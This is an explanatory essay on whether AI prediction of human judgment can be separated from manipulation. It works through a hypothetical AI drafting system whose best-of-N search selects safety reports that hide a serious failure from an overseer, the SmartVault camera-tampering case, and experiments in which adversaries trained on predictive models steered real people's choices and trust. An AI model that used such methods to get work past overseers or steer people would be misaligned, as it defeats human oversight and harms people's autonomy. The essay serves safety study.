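# Whether accurate prediction of humans can be separated from the capacity to manipulate them

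## What is the difference between predicting people and manipulating them?

Many AI systems have to anticipate people. A chatbot that explains things well relies on a sense of what its users will understand, and a system that learns from human ratings learns which answers people rate highly. The same knowledge could help the system, or whoever runs it, get a particular response from people whether or not the facts warrant it. This raises the question for AI safety of whether a machine can predict people without also being able to manipulate them, or giving someone else that ability.

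Suppose an AI company uses one of its systems to draft the safety report on a new product. The report lists the tests the staff ran, describes what went wrong and concludes that the product is or is not fit for release. A human overseer reads the draft and approves it or sends it back. The tests turned up one serious failure among several hundred passes.

The system might predict a 90% chance that the overseer will accept one draft and a 60% chance for another. It can use such forecasts honestly, for example to find and rewrite paragraphs that the overseer is likely to misread.

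Acting on a forecast of whether a draft will be accepted requires a further step, such as writing twenty drafts, checking the forecast for each and submitting the one most likely to be accepted. Something also has to make acceptance the goal. Training may have done this by strengthening the habits that led to accepted drafts, or the goal may come from an engineer who runs the drafts through a forecasting tool that wasn't itself trained to get drafts accepted.

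P(accept | d) is the forecast probability that the overseer accepts draft d, and the procedure submits the draft for which it is highest. The report's accuracy affects the choice only to the extent that the overseer would notice inaccuracy. The winning draft may be the clearest one, but it may also be the one that puts the serious failure in a footnote on page 40, by which point this overseer has usually stopped reading closely.

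A *human model* is any representation, learned or built by hand, that lets a system anticipate what people will think, choose or approve. A *predictor* takes a situation and returns probabilities of what will happen, here of how people will respond. A *planner* compares possible actions or outputs by their expected results and picks one. In this case, the tool that returns "90%" is a predictor, its human model is whatever inside it represents the overseer's habits, and the twenty-draft procedure is a very simple planner.

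P(accept | d) is also ambiguous. It could be an *observational prediction*, a forecast of what follows when a situation arises in the usual way, such as that overseers accept nine in ten of the reports they receive with long appendices. Or it could be an *interventional prediction*, which is the kind a planner needs. This is a forecast of what follows if someone deliberately brings the situation about, for instance by adding a long appendix to this particular report. The two can differ because careful teams may write both longer appendices and sounder reports.

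### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's belief or choice by any form of communication, including giving sound reasons. Manipulation is narrower, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

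In an influential version of the bypassing view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The footnote on page 40 fits this definition well. Nagging and guilt trips don't, because the target can easily notice them, yet most people would still call them manipulative.

In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which is one of the trickery views, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A false belief falls short, and so does attention that dwells on what matters less. A draft of the safety report can therefore be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true, for example by devoting its first thirty pages to the tests that went well. But peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not trick anybody, so some philosophers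 count non-coercive pressure as a separate form of manipulation. A draft could apply such pressure by dwelling on how many colleagues will lose their bonuses if the launch slips.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it works only if these hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study classes deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's choices by force, and from nudging, which changes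 how the options are laid out.

They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs in every attempt at manipulation, because the attempt fails to respect the person's own deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and on whether the change is bad for the person. If our overseer happens to read page 40 carefully and rejects the draft, the attempt causes process harm but no outcome harm. The distinction mattered in the experiments, where the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much the attempts influenced people.

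The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when the influence comes from a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform and keeps those that increase a targeted behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It could easily end up with influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One answer is that the algorithm does manipulate, because manipulation never required intent. Another is that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or exerts an influence that merely resembles manipulation. Michael Klenk instead defines a manipulator as someone who influences others while disregarding whether the method shows them any reason to go along.

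Klenk's account seems to fit the drafting case best. A planner built to choose drafts by their predicted acceptance does not distinguish between drafts that win through good reasons and those that win through bad ones. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". She was writing about people, but her words could also describe the twenty-draft procedure.

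A workable definition for machines can therefore leave out intent. *Manipulation* is steering someone's belief or choice by exploiting weaknesses or hiding what matters, instead of by giving good reasons. "Steering" still excludes accidents, such as a misprint that misleads the overseer, because no person or process selected the misprint for its effect.

### How well machines predict people now

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how accurate the predictors are. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. The data, transcribed into plain language, came from 160 psychology experiments and included more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. Many of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. In some, for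 example, participants gamble repeatedly on machines with unknown payoffs. The team trained the model on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%.

The measure was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choice a person actually made. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised models from cognitive science 0.56. These scores correspond to typical (geometric-mean) probabilities for the actual choice of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively, so Centaur's predictions were a real improvement but still far from perfect.

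Centaur still predicted people better than Llama in some changed settings. The training data included an experiment framed as a story about spaceships. When the story was about magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and Llama 0.63, where lower is better. On logical reasoning, which the team deliberately left out of the training data, they scored 1.65 and 1.92. Training on human choices helped there too, but a score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the answer the person gave.

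Critics have asked how much of Centaur's apparent success reflects insight into people, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that regularities hidden in the dataset contribute to it. A planner could use Centaur's forecasts to manipulate people even if the model doesn't resemble a human mind, as long as the forecasts are reliable. But regularities peculiar to a collection of laboratory tasks would not carry over to an overseer reading a safety report, so the objection does affect how far to trust Centaur's results. The dataset also leans heavily towards Western, educated and rich populations and includes little about how individuals differ.

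*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduces Chiron, which comes closer to the overseer's situation. Chiron predicts a person's next answers from what that person has written or answered before. It also predicts how groups will respond to different versions of a scenario, such as two framings of a workplace negotiation. The team adapted an existing language model using questionnaires, essays, blogs, social media posts and the results of social science experiments. The training and test data together cover 288,307 personal records and about 1.4 million individual decisions. Few experimenters release their participants' individual answers, so the team constructed virtual respondents whose combined answers match the published averages, spreads and effects.

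For individuals, the test was to predict answers that the researchers had withheld from a person's record. Across 29 domains, Chiron got 50.4% of them right, while three leading general-purpose models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) got between 39.3% and 41.8%. In four domains absent from its prediction training, Chiron's score fell to 39.1%, still ahead of the other models but not by much. A fair standard for these scores has to allow for the fact that people do not always give the same answers twice. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study in which researchers built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The simulations reproduced these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

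Groups are easier to predict than individuals, and someone choosing a message for a large audience doesn't need to know what any one reader will think. On 15 experiments that it had not seen in training, Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of 42 comparisons. The correlation between its predicted effect sizes and the actual ones was 0.873, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, compared with 0.540 to 0.703 for the other models. That correlation is based on only 25 effects from eight studies, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

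Language models have a good part of this ability without special training. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, now an old model, to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. Special training improves predictions further. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a smaller model on data from 210 experiments with some 400,000 participants. In studies new to the model, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the same model without that training.

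Chiron infers people's dispositions and the effects of framing, and Ye and colleagues warn that such inferences could enable targeted persuasion or manipulation. They call for human oversight and safeguards against manipulative steering in any system that tailors itself to psychological profiles. They intend Chiron for scientific research only and rule out covert surveillance and unauthorised profiling. But they have also published the model, code and data, so it is largely up to the people who download them to respect those limits.

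### Knowledge, incentive and use

Chiron's training does not reward it for changing anyone's mind. It has much of the knowledge a manipulator would want, but no evident incentive to manipulate. Whether prediction can be separated from manipulation is therefore several questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

The question about knowledge is whether a system can be good at forecasting people and yet be of little help in finding what would sway them. Perhaps being able to forecast how overseers respond to ordinary reports is of little use in forecasting how they would respond to a report optimised to get past them. Or perhaps developers could build a system that is excellent at running and describing safety tests but has hardly any model of people. Building such a system looks difficult if it learns from human writing, since GPT-4 can forecast the results of survey experiments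 even though nobody set out to make it do so.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. To find such incentives, the paper recommends drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking whether any path from the system's action to its reward runs through a person's beliefs or behaviour. In our case one does, because the draft affects what the overseer believes, that belief affects the verdict, and the verdict sets the reward. If the company instead scored each draft by comparing it automatically with the test logs, that path would disappear, although the system might be just as able to forecast the overseer as before. The paper stresses that a system with an incentive to manipulate may not do so, because it may have too little data or capacity.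 Removing the incentive does not guarantee safety either.

A predictor that gains nothing from what people decide can still be used by a planner or a person who does. Binz and colleagues suggest that experimenters could use Centaur to learn which study designs would produce the largest effects, which is a legitimate use. A campaign manager could similarly use a model like Chiron to learn which messages would produce the largest effects. The question is whether anything about the predictor, or the terms on which people can use it, could allow the experimenter's request and block the campaign manager's.

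## How could a predictor of human judgment be turned into a way of steering it?

A campaign manager who has downloaded a model like Chiron doesn't need to retrain it to influence voters. A short program can apply the twenty-draft procedure to campaign messages instead of safety reports.

1. A predictor takes any output, such as a report or a message, and returns P(approve | output), the probability that the overseer approves of it.
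2. A planner can get this forecast for many outputs and keep the output for which it is highest.
3. Some of the outputs within the planner's reach would win approval without deserving it, and would win it more reliably than any deserving output.
4. The more outputs the planner tries, the likelier it is that one of these is among them.
5. So with enough search, the planner will probably choose an output that wins approval without deserving it.

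Turning the predictor into a way of steering judgment only adds a loop around it and leaves the predictor itself unchanged. The predictor gives the same forecast for a draft whether an editor checks that one draft or a planner checks ten thousand.

AI developers routinely use predictions of human judgment to select or train a system's answers. They train *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between answers to score new ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for these models, describes their use wherever an estimate of human preferences would help. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a request and a program returns the one with the highest score, without changing either model. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, so much of the search for such answers happens before anyone uses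 the system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of these methods, warns that a larger N can make it easier to find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the argument with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted footage and say whether it looks good, and a second model learns to predict their verdicts. A planner then searches for actions whose footage people are predicted to like. Some of these actions protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whether or not one is there. If the footage looks the same, the predicted verdict is the same too, so the planner's search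 doesn't favor the actions that protect the diamond.

More cameras and closer attention would make it harder to fool the people watching the vault. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but don't want to rely on them, because a planner that can find sufficiently sophisticated plans may get around them.

### An example with three kinds of report

Suppose the company's drafting system from the previous section writes safety reports, of which 1% are flawed but convincing, 9% are sound and 90% are poor. The overseer approves 95% of the flawed but convincing reports, 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the poor ones, and the predictor forecasts these approval rates exactly. The planner draws n drafts at random and submits one with the highest forecast.

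A flawed but convincing report wins whenever the batch contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A sound report wins if the batch contains at least one sound report and none that are flawed but convincing, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ. A poor report wins only if every draft is poor, which has probability 0.90ⁿ.

| Drafts compared | Winner is flawed but convincing | Winner is sound | Winner is poor | Overseer approves |
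|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 56% | 35% | 64% |
| 25 | 22% | 71% | 7% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | under 0.01% | 90% |
| 500 | over 99% | under 1% | about 0% | 95% |

Comparing ten drafts cuts the chance of submitting a poor report from 90% to 35%. The chance of submitting a sound one peaks at 71% with 25 drafts. After that, reports with convincing flaws replace sound ones while the approval rate keeps rising, so a company that tracked only approvals would think its reports were still improving. Best-of-N sampling with real reward models often follows a similar pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common trend in which performance first rises and then falls as N grows.

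More accurate forecasts wouldn't help, because the overseer makes the mistakes in this example and the forecasts are already perfect. With 500 drafts, the predictor gives the winning report a 95% chance of approval, and the overseer approves 95% of such reports.

The rarity of convincing flaws doesn't offer much protection. If 1% of drafts contain one, the planner needs 69 drafts for an even chance of finding it. If one in a million does, the planner needs about 700,000, which is a lot for a safety report but manageable for a short advertisement. A planner that revised its most promising drafts, instead of drawing new ones at random, might need far fewer.

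### When do convincing flaws beat sound work?

The result depends on the assumption that flawed but convincing reports score higher than sound ones. Suppose instead that the overseer approves 95% of sound reports and 80% of flawed but convincing ones. Search then protects against flawed reports, because one is selected only when the batch contains no sound report. Even if convincing flaws are as common as before, the highest-scoring draft is sound 61% of the time in a batch of 10 and more than 99.9% of the time in a batch of 100.

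The result of a long search depends on which reports have the highest forecasts, not on the average forecast for each kind. If the original figures held, but one sound report in nine were so well written that the overseer approved 95% of reports like it, these excellent reports would be exactly as common as the convincing flaws and have the same forecast. Even a very long search would then end in a sound report about half the time. If their approval rate were 96%, a long search would almost always end in one of them, although the average sound report would still score well below the average convincing flaw.

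Either an honest report or a misleading one could plausibly come first. If a product has a serious failure, an honest report has to disclose it, which lowers approval, while a misleading report can hide it. But a misleading report also has to be made consistent with everything the overseer can check, whereas an honest report already is.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how much this depends on the overseer's situation, using language models that are now old. Human and language-model judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not read. In consultancy, a single model with access to the story argued for one answer, which was right half the time. In debate, two such models argued for opposing answers. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers used a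 best-of-N loop in which another model, which couldn't see the story either, picked the arguments most likely to persuade a judge.

As the arguments became more persuasive, language-model judges became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. When the arguments were chosen from 16 candidates, the judges were right 54% of the time in consultancy and 76% in debate. The consultancy result implies that consultants with the right answer persuaded the judge only about 8 percentage points more often than consultants with the wrong one. Searching for more persuasive arguments had reduced the advantage of sound arguments in consultancy but not reversed it. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers, so search had more room to improve the defence of wrong ones. Human judges did better, with 78% accuracy in consultancy and 88% in debate.

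Which kind of report does best therefore depends partly on who else can address the overseer. An opponent with access to the test logs could point the overseer to page 40. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides newer evidence that hearing both sides helps people. Debate raised the accuracy of its human judges from 41% to 58%.

The debaters in the 2024 experiments also had a tool that showed judges which quotations really came from the story. Khan and colleagues expect their results to depend on this tool, because without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. An overseer who cannot check the test logs could be deceived in the same way, even with two systems arguing.

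### Search also finds the predictor's mistakes

Real predictors, unlike the one in the example, make mistakes of their own, so a planner that looks for the highest forecast tends to pick outputs that the predictor overrates. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect on simulated robots, where the simulator supplies the true quality of every action. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

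In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. A researcher watched 300 pairs of clips and judged which clip in each pair was better, and a small network, the scorer, learned to predict these preferences. A planner then used the scorer to choose the arm's movements. It started from a control program that opened the drawer in 10 runs out of 10. At each step it tried 256 variations on what that program would do and gave more weight to those with higher scores. When it gave nearly all the weight to the top scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the true measure of performance fell by 76%. In a recorded run, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

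The usual test did not reveal the problem, since the scorer was right on 97% of the pairs of clips it had not seen in training, the best result of any scorer in the study. The labels were also accurate, matching the true order in 97.6% of the pairs the researcher could decide. The problem seems to have come from 55 pairs the researcher could not tell apart, because the planner had to choose between options that were just as close.

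Another scorer, trained on 500 artificial labels, was right on 88% of new pairs, but among the planner's own candidates its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true quality. A predictor can therefore be accurate on ordinary cases and almost useless on the cases a planner generates, which are the ones an interventional prediction has to get right.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how wrong the forecasts can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across N candidates. If the planner picks the highest-scoring candidate, its true advantage over the average candidate can fall short of the forecast advantage by as much as σ√(N − 1). That is 3σ for 10 candidates, about 10σ for 100 and about 22σ for 500. The forecast advantage grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to √(2 log N) if the scores follow a bell curve, so the result the planner can guarantee gets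 worse as N grows. This is the worst case, in which the errors favour the winning candidate as much as possible, and most searches will do better.

Search improved performance on a window-opening task however many labels the scorer had. It also became safe on the drawer task when the scorer had 2,000 artificial labels instead of 500. Collecting some of the labels on the planner's own attempts helped most.

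Better data can thus make the forecasts match people's verdicts more closely without making those verdicts more accurate. If the predictor of the overseer's approval learns exactly which footnotes the overseer skips, its forecasts improve, but the planner also becomes better able to put the serious failure in one of them.

### Can people still check the result?

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that examining a system's output before anyone acts on it tells us less if the system models people. A model of people captures procedures such as approval or a quick judgment that something looks good. These procedures stand in for what people want on reflection, but Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish the two.

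In one example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, designs a transit network for a new city. The developers first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has learned only about transit, designs that look good to people are fairly strong evidence that it designs well. If it has also learned what people approve of, the designs may look good for that reason instead. Human judgment is then no longer an independent check, because the system used a model of that judgment to produce the designs.

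Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. An exam result is good evidence of how well a student knows the material if the student has studied it, but a high mark increasingly reflects skill at passing exams if the student has studied past exams instead.

The safety report example shows how much information an audit can lose. If the overseer approves a single random draft, the probability that it is sound rises from 9% to 20%. The best of 100 drafts is sound 37% of the time before the overseer reads it, and approval lowers that to 33% because the overseer approves reports with convincing flaws more often than sound ones. Suppose a second reviewer, with different blind spots, passes 90% of sound reports but only 10% of those with convincing flaws. If this reviewer passes the best of 100 drafts, the probability that it is sound rises from 37% to 84%.

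Bakshi and Bose ran into a version of this problem with their robots. In one method, a person checks the scorer by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's candidates, which establishes how far the planner should trust the scorer. The robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer did the ranking, and in all 10 when the other researcher did it. Much of the difference came from how the method handled ties, and a correction raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10, so the experiment is only weak evidence about shared blind spots. The mathematics shows more clearly that checker errors unrelated to the scorer's make the planner more cautious, while errors the two share can make it trust the scorer too much.

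The company could also ask the system itself whether the report is sound. Christiano and colleagues consider this remedy for the SmartVault. They imagine training a model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The resulting model might answer from all the information the predictor has about the vault, or it might predict what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both models would give the same answers on the simple cases, but if the human labels contain any mistakes, training favours the model that predicts people's beliefs, because it reproduces those mistakes. Training a model to answer honestly could therefore produce another predictor of human judgment.

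Some of the problem remains even if a system knows nothing about people. If developers reject each design that looks bad and adjust the system until one looks good, they are searching for designs that pass their own inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider the pressure much weaker, since a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it runs, not just when developers reject a design and revise the system. A critic of their essay pointed out that a system needs some information about people's preferences to satisfy them at all. An audit of a transit network may therefore never be completely independent, but it can still be more or less independent.

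### What does "close in design space" mean?

Kumar and Garrabrant also make a bolder claim: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space here means the space of all possible AGI systems, and two systems are close if a small deviation from one design, such as a bug, would produce the other. Developers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so they should want every system near the intended one to be safe too.

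One commenter said that the worry about a predictor being too close in design space to a manipulator sounded like magical thinking. The commenter gave the example of a police data scientist who wants to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. The commenter asked whether we should advise against this because the model would be too close in design space to one that attempts the perfect crime.

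A small fault can't turn every predictor into a manipulator. Changing a few numbers in a regression makes it less accurate but doesn't enable it to devise or carry out a plan, and the same is true of a model that only forecasts what people will say. Faults are more dangerous in a system that already contains a planner. For example, suppose a system that drafts reports is meant to rank them by their agreement with the test logs. One wrong line of code could turn it into a manipulator by making it rank them by predicted approval instead.

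"Close" could instead refer to how little someone would have to add to a predictor to steer people deliberately. Adding a search to the crime regression would achieve very little. Its inputs are likely to be a handful of facts about each case, many of which a criminal can't choose, and its forecasts are observational, so they may not hold for a crime arranged to fit them. A predictor of approval that accepts any text is much more useful to a planner, which can choose every word of the input. If the forecasts also remain accurate for texts written to score well, the planner only needs to add a loop that searches for high-scoring texts.

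By 2021 Garrabrant had come to emphasize a different sense of closeness, in which two systems are close if an overseer who can look inside them would struggle to tell them apart. With enough work, people might learn to notice when a system meant to think about physics had started to think about humans. It would be much harder to tell whether a system that legitimately thinks about humans is doing so to explain something or to mislead. The crime regression is again an easy case, since anyone can read all of it.

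The claim therefore does not hold for every predictor of human behaviour. It is much more plausible for a general model that can evaluate any message, especially if nobody can tell by inspecting the model's internals what it uses its knowledge for.

### Could we do without the human model?

Someone who accepts the argument might decide to build AI that doesn't model people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a system of this kind, called a behaviorist genie. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines this type as one that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could understand materials and technology extremely well while knowing too little psychology to manipulate its programmers.

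A ban on modelling humans would be severe and hard to enforce. Developers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human, even indirectly through something that humans affect. The AI could do little to help work out what people value, and according to Arbital, most of the other problems of building a safe genie would probably remain. A commenter on the page doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and adds that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something deeper is probably wrong with it.

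Avoiding human models also limits how people can supervise a system. Garrabrant discussed this trade-off in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. If people assess only a system's results, such as whether its answers to physics problems are correct, the system may learn little about people. If they also assess how it reasons, it will learn much more. Shah came to accept this point but still thought the oversight was worth it. Without it, a system would have to discover its own way of reasoning, which might be very hard for people to understand.

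Shah doubted that AI without human models could do enough of what people need, and worried that a vastly more capable version might quickly learn about humans anyway if it had goals that called for more resources. Garrabrant was less hopeful about oversight, and feared that nobody could distinguish legitimate reasoning about the overseer from attempts at manipulation. Garrabrant wasn't sure which approach was riskier, and wanted researchers to pursue both because neither looked satisfactory. Shah wouldn't have put resources into research on AI without human models, but favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

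## Has a model trained only to predict people been used to steer them?

Researchers have done this several times, in small tasks with real people. In an early and clear demonstration, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to people's choices in ordinary experiments, trained a second system to elicit particular choices from that network, and then tested the second system on new people.

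The first network was a recurrent network that processes a person's choices and their outcomes in order, keeps a running summary, and returns a probability for each possible next choice. Training raised the probability it gave to the choices people actually made and never rewarded it for changing a choice. The team then froze the network so that later training could not alter it.

The second system, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the adversary, controlled what the network experienced, such as which choices were rewarded. It learned by reinforcement learning, scoring whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. It needed far too many attempts to train on people, so the predictive network stood in for them. In the first task, the team tried 18 combinations of settings for up to 900,000 training steps each and kept the version that did best over 2,000 simulated sessions.

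In the final test, the frozen network received a real person's choices and updated its summary after each one. The adversary used that summary to choose what the person would encounter next.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a left and a right square on a screen. Each choice earned either one cent, shown by a smiley face, or nothing, shown by a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. People saw only the outcome for the square they chose. The adversary's goal was to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

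The team fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time even though both squares carried the same number of rewards. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may explain part of the gap.

The adversary mostly placed the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose it, and so unlikely to find them. For example, suppose a person is 90% likely to choose the target on half of the trials and 50% likely on the rest, or 70% overall. If the rewards were spread at random, choosing either square would be rewarded about a quarter of the time. If the adversary instead puts all 50 rewards (25 per square) on the trials where the target is 90% likely, the person will find about 22.5 of the target's rewards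 but only 2.5 of the other square's. Choosing the target is then rewarded 32% of the time, and choosing the other square 8% of the time. Preferring the target is a sensible response to the pattern of rewards that the adversary arranged.

In simulations, the adversary also used subtler tactics. It opened with a run of rewards on the target and then rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without losing the simulated person's interest. If the person strayed to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

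This is manipulation as defined earlier, since it works by hiding what matters. The researchers didn't tell the adversary to hide anything. They specified only the target and the limit on rewards, and the adversary's strategy came from the search.

### Did the adversary need a model of people in particular?

Perhaps the same tricks would work on any learner that responds to rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a simple learning rule that psychologists also use to model human choice. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of each option's value. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, it updates that option's estimate to Q + α(r − Q), where α sets how quickly it learns. It tends to choose the option with the higher estimate.

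The team fitted a second network to the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners and trained an adversary against it. That adversary was not given the rule Q-learners follow, but it got actual Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. The team then swapped the two adversaries.

| Adversary trained against | Tried on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | New people | 70% |
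| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Network fitted to people | Simulated Q-learner | 55.2% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |

Steering lost most of its effect with the wrong learner, so the adversary's success depended on what the predictor had captured about a particular kind of learner. But both swaps used simulated learners, so they don't directly measure how well the Q-learning adversary would have done with people.

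The network fitted to people in this task captured these habits with only ten recurrent units, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' supplementary information. The networks for the other two tasks had eight and three.

### Attention and trust

The second task tested attention. People saw one shape in each of 350 trials. They had to press the space bar if it was a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing if it was a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten shapes were "go" shapes. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a particular person was doing.

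The team fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, and tested the adversary on 139 others. The average number of errors rose from 9.5 with a random order to 11.7 with the adversary's order. The adversary placed more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people had been more likely to make errors. It couldn't put them all there, because a cluster of no-go shapes would probably have made people more alert.

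The adversary caused only two extra errors in 350 trials, but it did so without knowing anything about the individual, by exploiting how people's attention usually lapses. Someone who writes one report for many overseers would be in a similar position.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary, who acted as trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee then returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled amount. The team fitted the network to 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. They generally invested more after a larger repayment.

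Dezfouli and colleagues then trained two adversaries against the same frozen network. The first was scored on how much it earned over the ten rounds. The second received a single score at the end, which was higher the closer its total earnings were to the person's. The researchers tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155.

The adversary that maximised its own earnings began with large repayments and then cut them sharply, returning nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more than the random trustee, but a trustee could probably do that just by being less generous, because a random trustee gives away half of what it receives on average. The change in the adversary's repayments over the game is better evidence that it was steering people, since it gave up money early to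 build trust and then exploited that trust.

The other adversary reduced the gap in earnings, and it also had to steer people. If the person invests x units and the trustee returns a fraction f of the tripled amount, the person ends the round with 20 − x + 3xf and the trustee with 3x(1 − f). These are equal when f = 2/3 − 10/(3x). For an investment of 10 units, that means returning a third, close to the roughly 30% that the adversary returned. For an investment below 5 units, f would have to be negative, so no repayment can equalize the earnings. The adversary therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to get people to invest enough for it to balance the earnings.

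The researchers used the same predictor for a trustee that exploited people's trust and for one that shared the proceeds. The two trustees differed only in how the researchers scored them.

### A competition to bias people's choices

The task with two squares came from a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited research teams to bias people's choices as strongly as possible under the same limit of 25 rewards per option. They wanted to compare choice architecture with choice engineering. Choice architecture relies on general psychological principles, such as the importance of first impressions. Choice engineering uses a quantitative model of choice to search for whatever the model predicts will work best.

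The competition had a static track, in which teams fixed the rewards in advance, and a dynamic track, in which a program could respond to each person's choices. Even in the static track, there were about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each option over 100 trials.

Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the idea with simulated Q-learners. When the target's rewards came first and the other option's came last, as a choice architect might arrange them, the learners chose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one to 70%. Schedules optimised for a different model of choice did worse than the choice architect's rule of thumb, at 53% for the static schedule and 52% for the dynamic one.

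More than 3,000 people took part in the competition. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The winning schedule used the CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) model, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025). CATIE combines several tendencies, including repeating one's last choice and occasionally trying something else. Its schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition alone.

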